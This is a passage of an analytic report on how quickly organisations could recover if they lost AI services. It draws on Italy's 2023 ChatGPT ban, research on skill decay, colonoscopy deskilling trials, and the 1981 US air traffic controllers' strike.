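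The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared the work of more than 36,000 programmers in the four working days before the ban and the first four during it. They found no systematic fall in the output of experienced programmers, although this group closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers became more productive. They were about 8% more likely to do some productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

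One explanation is that ChatGPT was giving beginners faulty code and they could not spot the faults. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. If faulty answers were the reason, the result will not carry over to models that make far fewer mistakes.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They tracked 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban, and four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes to code, and proposals to change other people's code. Productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. They describe this as a 6.4% gain from access, though a 6.4% fall implies that access had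 raised output by 6.8%. The average Italian programmer in the data recorded about six of these actions a week, so the loss was roughly one action every two or three weeks.

Among beginners, defined as the quarter of programmers who had joined GitHub most recently, productivity fell by 15.2% during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended. More experienced programmers showed no significant change. The slow recovery is surprising because the beginners had ChatGPT back by then. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the ban caused a lasting disruption to how they worked. Some may also have abandoned projects when they got stuck.

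Programmers also took up about 8% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although this result is only marginally significant. If the effect is real, a withdrawal could slow the learning people need to replace the AI. That would depend on the skill, since a chatbot makes it easier to pick up a new programming language, but people may learn to work without a chatbot faster when they don't have one.

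### How users got round the ban

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Over that week, about 9% more Italians than expected connected to it through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block.

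Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers lost two days finding a way round the ban and then went back to work. If so, the substitution lag was about two days, but the substitute was the same service, accessed another way. Such a workaround would not work if the supplier refused to serve anyone or switched the model off.

All three studies probably also understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely, because some of the Italians in the data still had access through VPNs. Bonabi and colleagues tried to address this by looking at only the first week, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN by then, and found similar effects. This check is not very reassuring, because VPN searches rose most on the first working day. However, many companies forbid VPNs on their own machines, so the ban may have worked better in offices than at home.

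The papers differ on whether Italians had another AI to switch to. According to the 2024 paper, two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in the countries they studied, and that Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024. Their dates are more specific and probably more reliable, though anyone with a VPN could presumably have reached an American chatbot.

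GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, remained available. To see whether people had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Some switching would produce this pattern, but the gap is well within the margin of error, and the researchers conclude that few people switched.

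### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see effects on software development, which goes through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. That may be true in general, but it does not explain the difference in the overall results. In their own data, the largest weekly fall during the ban, 7.9%, came in the first week, 1 to 7 April, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied.

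The overall results may not conflict, since a true fall of 2% or 3% would fit both. Within the usual margin of error, the 2024 estimate for all programmers ranges from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, and the fall that Bonabi and colleagues found in the first week ranges from 1% to 14%.

The results for beginners are much harder to reconcile, because one study found that they improved and the other found that they lost 15% of their output. This may be partly because the studies define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky included everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half of their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues used only the newest quarter. Somebody with five years on the site may have been better off without ChatGPT's mistakes, while somebody with five months may have needed it to get started. Timing could matter too, as the improvement in the 2024 study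 peaked two days into the ban and then shrank.

The studies also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper mainly records whether a programmer did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues count how much each programmer did in a week. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they use counts, so this difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

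None of these measures shows how much useful software anyone produced. A programmer who saves the same work in ten small steps instead of two looks five times as active. The data also cover public projects, many of them run by volunteers, who can put off a task for a month when a hospital's software team often can't.

### What a short interruption can show about a long one

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is good evidence of how quickly people look for a way around a cut-off, and of how losing AI affects people who learned their trade without it. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, so a programmer with ten years' experience had spent nearly all of them working without it and would have had little time to forget how. The same ban could have a very different effect on people who had used AI throughout their careers, and no study of the 2023 ban can measure that effect.

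Four weeks is also too short for some kinds of harm to appear. If researchers had watched AccComp for only the first four weeks after it dropped its software, they would have found accountants who were busier and unhappier than before but still sending accounts to clients. They would probably have missed the errors, which took months to surface, and might also have missed the departure of the one person whose job was to know the rules.

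More staff could leave in a longer cut-off. One AccComp accountant had mainly done general bookkeeping and some fixed-asset work. After the change she spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. She stayed, but if a cut-off affected a whole industry, people with her skills would be in demand everywhere, and each one who left would deprive their employer of a worker who might also have taught others.

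Backlogs take time to build up as well. The invented insurer from the first section receives 1,000 claims a day and can settle 250 without AI. After a two-day cut-off, it has 1,500 unsettled claims. If it can then handle 1,200 a day, it clears them in eight working days. After a cut-off of 20 working days, it has 15,000 and needs another 75 working days, or 15 weeks, to catch up. A researcher who measured daily output would see the same shortfall on the second day as on the twentieth, although customers would be much worse off by the twentieth.

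But short studies can also make a long interruption look worse than it would be. People lose time at first because they are surprised, and the surprise wears off. Releases by Italian programmers recovered after two days. In the data of Bonabi and colleagues, the fall in productivity shrank from 7.9% in the first week to less than 1% in the third, then returned to 7.4% in the fourth. These figures are too noisy to show a trend, but the loss did not appear to grow steadily. Even at AccComp, the accountants eventually learned to do a task that some of them had never done by hand, though they needed a lot of help from a supplier that was still willing to give it.

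## How fast do people lose unaided skill, and how fast does it return?

People who stop using a skill usually lose it over months, and can get much of it back within hours or days of starting again. Relearning takes longer if they have forgotten most of the skill, and people who never learned it need the full initial training. An employer who loses an AI service may have all three kinds of worker in the same job.

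Suppose that three handlers at the invented insurer approve fraud checks prepared by an AI agent. Anna did the checks by hand for ten years before she started approving the agent's work a year ago. Ben did them by hand for six months, eight years ago. Chloe joined last year and has never done one alone. All three have the same daily figure of 40 approved checks. When the agent stops, Anna works slowly and has to look things up, but she can still recognize a suspicious claim. Ben has forgotten most of what he knew, and Chloe has to learn the work for the first time.

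### Savings in relearning

Ben will probably relearn the job faster than he first learned it. Psychologists call the difference "savings". If someone took 100 hours to learn a task and 40 to relearn it, the savings are 60%. People can show savings even when they fail a test of what they remember. Testing Ben on the morning of the cut-off would show what he can do that day, but could badly underestimate what he could do a month later.

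In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in microsurgery (surgery under strong magnification). The students had to close a slit in a thin silicone tube with 12 stitches. Their median time was 28.5 minutes straight after the course and 34.1 minutes a year later, with almost no practice since. After resting for about five minutes, they tried again and were back to their old speed.

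Half an hour of practice therefore brought them back to a speed that had first taken eight hours of training to reach, a saving of more than 90% in training time. Some of this recovery was probably a warm-up effect. The students had sewn six practice stitches before the earlier tests but none before the test a year later, so they may have forgotten less than their times suggest.

The quality of the students' work recovered more slowly. It fell from 9 to 7 out of 12 and was still below its old level on the second attempt. Errors rose from 42 to 56, mainly because the students dropped the needle and thread more often. On the second attempt, a typical student still made five more errors than straight after the course, though that difference could be due to chance. If an insurer's claims handlers recovered in the same way, they would soon settle claims at their old pace but get more of them wrong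 than before.

The model by Frigerio and colleagues assumes that skills return at the same speed as they fade. The students took a year to lose about a quarter of the speed they had gained from the course, and half an hour to regain it, so the assumption is much too pessimistic for a rusty physical skill. It may still be too optimistic for a skill like Ben's, but a stitching exercise that takes eight hours to learn isn't enough evidence to tell.

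### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on how well people retain trained skills they don't use. People lost almost no skill immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

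People kept their skill at physical and speed-based tasks better than at mental and accuracy-based ones. Fraud checking is a mental task in which accuracy matters, so this is discouraging for the insurer. However, these figures describe people who didn't use the skill at all. Anna still reads claims every day, even if she has already seen an agent's assessment of them, and that probably preserves some of her skill.

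Such averages rest on less evidence than they appear to. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review with 1,344 results from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews covered a modest number of studies, most of which retested people after short intervals. The larger review covers only skills that involve movement, so it is a better guide to surgery than to claims handling.

Medical studies give some idea of how fast skills decline. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months. The skill of inserting a catheter for kidney dialysis lasts more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* reports that medical students lost skill at the harder keyhole tasks after only 11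 weeks, and finds no precise timeframe that holds across skills.

Findings also differ on how much skill people lose. The Australian review cites evidence that health workers kept at least part of their skills for four months to two years, but also that trainee surgeons completely lost a shoulder-surgery skill within six months. Those trainees had learned the skill on a simulator and then not used it, which is closer to Ben's history than to Anna's.

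Most of this research concerns beginners, as the Australian review notes. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* likewise found little data on senior doctors, and few studies designed mainly to measure decay. Someone who has practised for 20 years probably forgets more slowly than someone who took a short course, but there is little evidence on how large the difference is.

Airline pilots should be a good test because they are experienced and often fly with the automation on. But the pilot failure rate that Park and colleagues used doesn't show which skills the pilots had lost or how much practice they would have needed to pass. If the pattern that Arthur and colleagues found also holds in a cockpit, pilots should keep their feel for the controls longer than their ability to work out what to do when an instrument fails.

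### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI makes experienced professionals worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths, which they then used on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done there without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and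 each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors still had AI and alternated between days with it and days without it, yet Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* presents this as what happens when the technology suddenly disappears. In the second period, the doctors averaged about 34 unaided examinations each, or two or three a week. It is hard to believe that people with 28 years' experience forgot within three months how to find an adenoma while they were still looking for them every week.

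A change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the fall is weak evidence of how fast skill decays, and attention could presumably return much faster than lost knowledge.

The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed time to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have been rushing, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The centre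 with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which might partly reflect an unusually good three months followed by more ordinary ones.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. Their attention may have slipped so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, the patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference may be due to chance.

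*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises objections that other doctors have published. One is that the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportional fall (about 20%) as in the headline measure, and only narrowly missed statistical significance. A better objection is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, although these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate fall.

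### What happened when doctors lost the AI for good

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians apart from the Polish study. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 comes much closer to a withdrawal of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

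| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors appear to have stayed above their starting point, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

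Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, fading once doctors no longer use AI regularly. That would reconcile the two studies. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though doctors may naturally improve over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

The same problem affects the less experienced Norwegians, whose three phases were spread over about two years. For the experienced doctors, the more serious problem is that the AI never helped them, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The last phase also lasted for months, and an average over months could hide a bad first fortnight, which would matter a great deal to a hospital that had just lost its AI.

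Even the Polish result would probably not create a substitution lag. A clinic that finds adenomas in 22.4% of patients instead of 28.4% misses them in about 60 more people per thousand. That is a serious harm, but the clinic is still examining patients, and few health authorities would close it. The lag is zero unless minimum service includes a detection rate between those two figures.

### Forgetting or just trying less?

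Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through a set of problems, and some had help from an AI that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

| | Solved without AI: earlier AI users | Solved without AI: others | Skipped: earlier AI users | Skipped: others |
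|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the opening problems, but weak participants with an AI could easily pass that test, so the exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before giving anyone an AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

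The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. Some participants gave up and skipped problems. If they would have solved those problems, the extra skipping could explain about half of the gap in each experiment. The comparison group also had more recent practice, having just done up to a dozen problems by themselves.

Participants received a fixed fee and lost nothing by skipping a problem. A claims handler with a queue of angry customers has much more reason to keep going, so this kind of loss would probably be smaller in a real cut-off, or pass within days. But Liu and colleagues did not test anyone later, so they cannot say whether the effect lasts an hour or a month. They suggest that an AI that answers in seconds may make ordinary work feel slower and harder. If so, somebody who has worked with AI for years might take longer to readjust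 than somebody who has used it for 15 minutes.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints. Both groups had done about equally well beforehand, but participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect how interested they were in the task.

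### People who never learned

The AI let Chloe do the job without acquiring a skill, rather than eroding one she already had. Two of the most quoted experiments on AI and deskilling are about this failure to acquire skill.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 tutors in high-school mathematics classes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the nearly 1,000 students were in Turkey and worked in three groups. One had an ordinary chatbot, one had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and one had only the usual materials, such as textbooks. In practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with only the usual materials, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The hint-giving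 version largely avoided this harm.

In early 2026, Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, published a similar experiment with programmers. According to InfoQ, the 52 mostly junior engineers had used Python regularly for at least a year. They were given two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and then a quiz. Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had written the code by hand averaged 67%. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, though InfoQ reports it as 17% lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

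The biggest gap was in questions about debugging, the skill a company would need most if it lost its AI and had to maintain code the AI had written. Engineers who had asked the AI to explain ideas scored 65% or more, while those who had handed the coding over to it scored below 40%.

A quiz is a poor measure of whether someone can do a job. An engineer who fails a question about Trio could still read the documentation, ask a colleague or experiment until the code works. The knowledge gap was also small, since the engineers without AI had learned what they knew in about 25 minutes, and the others could presumably have caught up in about the same time. Catching up could be harder for someone who skipped thousands of such lessons over several years and then needed them all in the same month.

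Other experiments have found less harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested people without AI after they had used it to investigate the cause of a problem, and found no sign that using it had made them worse. Those with less education even did slightly better. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles improved with or without AI. Those who could get AI help cheaply improved by about a third less than those who had none, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

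The puzzle study also found that people who had used AI did worse without it than their earlier results suggested, while people who hadn't used AI did slightly better than theirs suggested. An insurer that judged Chloe by her 40 approvals a day would overestimate her unaided ability by even more.

Very little of this research covers the weeks after people lose an AI. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework suffered lasting losses. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people's accuracy straight after using AI declined from week to week. The paper also compares several recent experiments on AI and learning, and concludes that none of them replaces a delayed test of people's unaided checking. The Norwegian trial remains the closest to a test of withdrawing AI from working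 professionals, but its AI only pointed at growths on a screen and did not read the patient's notes, make a diagnosis or write the report.

### How much would this add to the lag?

The offices in the earlier example needed 80 trained handlers to provide minimum service by hand. Suppose a third office, Office C, still employs 100 people who once knew the job but work at 60% of their old level when the AI stops. Together they can do the work of 60 trained handlers, so they need to get back to 80% of their old level to provide minimum service.

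If they close a fixed fraction of the gap in each unit of time, as in Frigerio's model, the time this takes is:

t = h × log₂[(1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁)]

Here h is the time they need to halve the gap to full skill, s₀ is the level they start from and s₁ is the level they need. With 100 people, s₀ is 0.6 and s₁ is 0.8, so the gap has to halve once. If the office had kept only 85 people, each would need to get back to 94% of full skill, which takes about 2.8 halvings.

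| Time to halve the gap | Lag with 100 people | Lag with 85 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 days | 5.5 days |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 2 months | 2 months | 5.5 months |

Losing 15 people nearly triples the lag, although the office still employs more than the 80 it needs. Spare staff let the office reach minimum service before anyone has fully recovered. In this model, recovery is slowest at the end, and the microsurgery students' work suggests that this may also be the part that involves quality.

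The top row seems about right for people like Anna, who would be practising all day from the first morning of the cut-off. Half an hour of practice was enough for the students to recover their speed. The middle row is a reasonable guess for people like Ben, whose earlier learning should make relearning much quicker than the original course. The bottom row is more likely when people can't see their own mistakes. A student surgeon notices a dropped needle at once, but a handler who passes a fraudulent claim may not find out for months, if ever. At the Finnish accounting firm, where mistakes went unnoticed for months, the accountants were still improving two years later.

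Skill loss among people who once knew the job and are still employed would therefore probably add days or weeks to the lag, or months if the work depends on judgement and the office has few people to spare. Nobody has tested professionals who have delegated most of their work to AI for five or ten years, so the estimate could be too low for them.

It also changes quickly if some of the staff never learned the job. Suppose 30 of Office C's 100 people are like Chloe. Even at full skill, the other 70 would be 10 handlers short of minimum service until the 30 newcomers could each do a third of a trained handler's work. That would take three months if they progressed steadily through the nine-month course from the earlier example, or longer if the experienced handlers had to stop settling claims to teach them.

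## What if the trained people have left or were never trained?

An employer that has let its trained people go may be able to rehire enough of them within weeks. If it has to train newcomers instead, rebuilding the workforce can take years, although service may recover much sooner. In 1981 the US government fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. Most flights continued, but nine years later the country still had fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike.

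### How a recall pool runs out

Suppose the insurer brings in AI agents and dismisses 100 claims handlers. A week later, nearly all of the handlers could still do the job. Over the following years, some retire or fall ill, and others find work they wouldn't give up for a few months of emergency employment. In a licensed occupation, a person's licence may have lapsed even if they still have the skill. Those willing to return forget more each year, so they need a longer refresher. Eventually the refresher takes as long as the course for newcomers, so calling back former handlers saves no time.

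As an invented example, suppose that the insurer has 100 former handlers and needs 30 of them back. Each year 15% of those remaining become unavailable, and half of the rest would accept an offer. After three years, 61 are still available and about 31 would come. After four years, only 26 would come, which is too few, even though 52 could still do the work. If better pay raised acceptance to 70%, the insurer could still recall enough people after five years, and if everyone accepted, after seven.

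Insurers have less time to recall former staff if several of them lose their AI at once. People who have worked for two insurers may be on both recall lists, but they can return to only one employer. Two insurers could each have a convincing list of 30 names, with only 40 different people across both lists.

### The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. At the end of July 1981, it had 13,205 fully qualified controllers and 3,039 trainees, according to *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress. In August, more than 11,000 controllers went on strike and lost their jobs, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991). About 3,400 fully qualified controllers remained, roughly a quarter of the July number.

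Supervisors went back to the radar screens, the armed forces lent some of their own controllers, and those who had not joined the strike kept working. The FAA reduced their workload with restrictions that cut traffic by about 20%. It also cut the number of sectors on the routes between airports from 721 to 558. A sector is a section of airspace that a controller is responsible for, so fewer sectors require fewer controllers, but each controller has more airspace to watch.

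If minimum service meant 80% of normal traffic, the lag was probably a matter of days. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, examined the system between late August and mid-December 1981 and judged it as safe as before the strike. It also said the FAA should keep limiting traffic until the agency had enough qualified staff.

Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. The figure for 1990 comes from GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

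| Date | Fully qualified controllers | Share of July 1981 level |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,205 | 100% |
| Just after the strike | about 3,400 | 26% |
| September 1985 | 8,315 | 63% |
| September 1990 | about 10,800 | 82% |

Traffic recovered much sooner than staffing. The 74 major facilities that GAO studied handled 26 million take-offs, landings and other operations in the first half of 1981, and more than 28 million in the first half of 1985. But by September 1985 they had 57% as many fully qualified controllers as before. Anyone who looked only at traffic would have concluded that the system had fully recovered in less than four years.

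The controllers would have disagreed, since 70% of those who worked radar said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times. Their supervisors thought this was true of 38% of them, and facility managers thought it was true of only 4%. Managers had an interest in saying that their facilities were coping, and controllers in complaining, but the overtime records support the controllers. Overtime across the system rose from about 377,000 hours in the financial year 1980 to 908,000 in 1985, so the FAA was still relying on overtime as an emergency measure four years after the strike.

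After looking at GAO's evidence, the Flight Safety Foundation also changed its mind and concluded that the system was no longer as safe as it had been before the strike. The reduced workforce had apparently been safe with a fifth less traffic, but became less so as flights returned. GAO recommended limiting traffic again until staffing improved. The same could happen at an insurer that gets through a cut-off by handling only urgent claims. It may reach minimum service quickly, then start making mistakes when it resumes ordinary claims.

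The pre-strike workforce may not be the right benchmark for full recovery, because the FAA believed it had employed more controllers than it needed and planned to rebuild to a level several thousand lower. It had met its target of about 12,500 controllers by September 1985, but a third were still trainees. By October 1991 it had a higher target of about 18,300 and was only 4% short, although GAO found much larger gaps at some of the country's busiest facilities. Depending on the measure, recovery took days, about four years or more than ten.

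### Why replacing the controllers took so long

The FAA had enough applicants. By November 1985, about 13,400 candidates had entered its academy, more than the number of controllers it had fired. But only about half of the new recruits got through both the academy and the training at their facility, whereas the FAA had planned for 65%. GAO's failure and withdrawal rates for each stage imply that, of every 100 people who entered the academy to work at a centre controlling traffic between airports, only about 38 qualified. The FAA's main explanations were that fewer applicants than before had aviation experience and that the entrance tests had problems.

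If every trainee qualified, Office B from the earlier calculation could go from 10 handlers to the required 80 in 21 months. If half the trainees failed, the number of handlers would double with each course instead of tripling, and the office would need 30 months.

The number of controllers grew far more slowly than in either version of that example. After the strike, the number of fully qualified controllers took a little over three years to double. At that pace, Office B would need almost ten years to go from 10 handlers to 80. It should do better than that, because its course takes nine months, while a new controller needed two years or more. But growth in the number of controllers then slowed to 30% over the next five years, when the formula would have predicted faster and faster growth.

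Part of that slowdown had little to do with teaching. The FAA had met its overall staffing target, and GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) notes that the number of trainees fluctuated with budgets. Retirements also cancelled out some of the gains. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how fast controllers can be trained. They do suggest that estimates shouldn't assume an organisation will keep training at full speed until it has finished, since a government has other things to spend money on once planes are flying again.

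The supply of instructors was still a serious constraint. The FAA had to use every available controller as an instructor, including people who had barely finished learning. One told GAO that they had been fully qualified for eight months and were already training a second student, both times "against my will". Some trainees were teaching other trainees. According to GAO, some facilities still could not provide enough qualified instructors in 1987, even with extra overtime.

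Newcomers also take up the time of the people who are keeping the service going. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, include this cost in a model of how firms choose between junior and senior workers. Each junior uses up a fraction φ of a senior's time and supplies η units of work, where both numbers are between 0 and 1. If junior and senior work can be added together, an office with S seniors and J juniors produces:

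output = S − φJ + ηJ

Suppose that 50 experienced handlers take on 30 trainees, each of whom uses 30% of a handler's time and does 20% of a handler's work. The office then does the work of 47 handlers, three fewer than if it had taken on nobody. It gains from the trainees only once the share of a handler's work each one does (η) is larger than the share of a handler's time each one uses (φ). A manager with a growing backlog will be tempted to postpone the training, and each month of delay lengthens the lag.

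### Can training go faster in an emergency?

Before the strike, controllers took an average of four to five years to qualify. Afterwards the government waived a rule on the minimum time at each grade before promotion, and new controllers could qualify in about half the time. At least some of the original training period had therefore been compulsory waiting. An employer that estimates its lag from the usual length of training may overestimate it, because some of that time may also be compulsory waiting.

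The FAA also created the job of air traffic assistant, for people who did mainly clerical work and did not control traffic. It had nearly 1,500 of them by September 1985. They needed far less training than controllers, who were freed for work only they could do. Similarly, an insurer could have new recruits collect documents and answer calls from their first week while experienced handlers decide the claims.

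But faster training may have produced less capable controllers. About half the controllers and supervisors in GAO's survey thought trainees were poorly prepared when they began training on the job. They also said the on-the-job training was weak on back-up systems, emergency procedures, holding patterns and bad weather. Managers rated the training adequate to excellent. GAO did not test the new controllers against those who had trained before the strike, so we can't tell from the survey who was right. The complaints are plausible, though, because emergencies are rare and someone who trains for half as long will see fewer of them.

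### Why the FAA did not call the strikers back

Thousands of experienced controllers were still in the country after the strike. In 1986 a bill in Congress proposed rehiring at least 500 of them a year for two years. GAO pointed out that nobody knew how long it would take to retrain and recertify them, or how many wanted to come back.

GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) describes a survey of current staff, managers and fired controllers. Over 60% of the current workforce opposed rehiring some of the strikers, as did 85% of managers at the largest facilities. In 1987 GAO reported that most staff still objected, because they thought rehiring strikers could hurt morale.

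Many controllers could therefore no longer be recalled, even though they were still young enough and skilled enough to return. An insurer would not face the same hostility between strikers and those who had worked through a strike, but its former employees may resent how it treated them. Handlers who trained an AI system and then lost their jobs to it might refuse to come back, or might ask for a lot of money.

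The people still in their jobs may leave too. When GAO surveyed 558 controllers who could retire then or within two years, 84% said they would retire as soon as they could. The FAA had assumed 14%, based on past behaviour. Many of the controllers were worried about proposed changes to federal pensions, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. Still, the controllers closest to retirement were presumably among the FAA's most experienced teachers.

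### How far the strike resembles a loss of AI

The fast part of the FAA's recovery depended on 3,400 people who had been controlling aircraft the day before the strike. They had no skills to relearn, and their radar and radios still worked. After an AI cut-off, an employer might have to find people, retrain them and rebuild the procedures at the same time.

The FAA could also borrow controllers from the armed forces, which had trained their own and were not affected by the strike. An insurer that loses a single AI supplier might borrow claims handlers from another firm, or pay it to take some of the claims. If several suppliers withheld service at once, other insurers would be short of handlers too, unless some had kept doing the work by hand. The FAA also had the authority to tell airlines to fly less, whereas an insurer can make customers wait but can't limit how many claims arrive after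 a flood.

For these reasons, the first few weeks without AI would probably be harder than the first few weeks of the strike. Recovery over the following years may be faster than it was after the strike, since few jobs that AI does today take as long to learn as air traffic control.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Newcomers can learn some of a job from a manual, but much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and often never write down. An experienced claims handler may know that a certain garage always adds an hour of labour to its invoices, or that a strange-looking claim is normal for a dairy farm. The insurer can lose this knowledge without noticing, because it isn't on any list of procedures.

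Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI makes the loss harder to see. AI produces work that looks as good as people's work, so managers conclude that they no longer need people's abilities. They hire fewer juniors, and the organisation loses the apprenticeships that passed those abilities on. Rohde calls the first stage "capability masking" and the second "capability erosion". His paper has no new data and takes most of its evidence from software development, so it describes what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

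His most useful evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Experienced programmers worked on their own large open-source projects and were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. They reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which older versions of a program a change must not break. The tools are now out of date, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to current AI. The trial still suggests that the programmers knew important things that were not in the files, which a newly hired programmer would presumably also have lacked.

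Tacit knowledge may also explain why a fall in junior hiring would not hurt at first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from books and courses, while making knowledge from experience more valuable. If so, employers will keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. They will have plenty of tacit knowledge for years, but when those staff retire, too few people will have learned from them.

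### Are fewer young people learning the work?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and compared the more exposed occupations with the less exposed.

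Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

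The gap among young workers comes from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Most of the missing workers never started in these jobs, so no employer could recall them after a cut-off. An employer that needed them would have to train them from the beginning.

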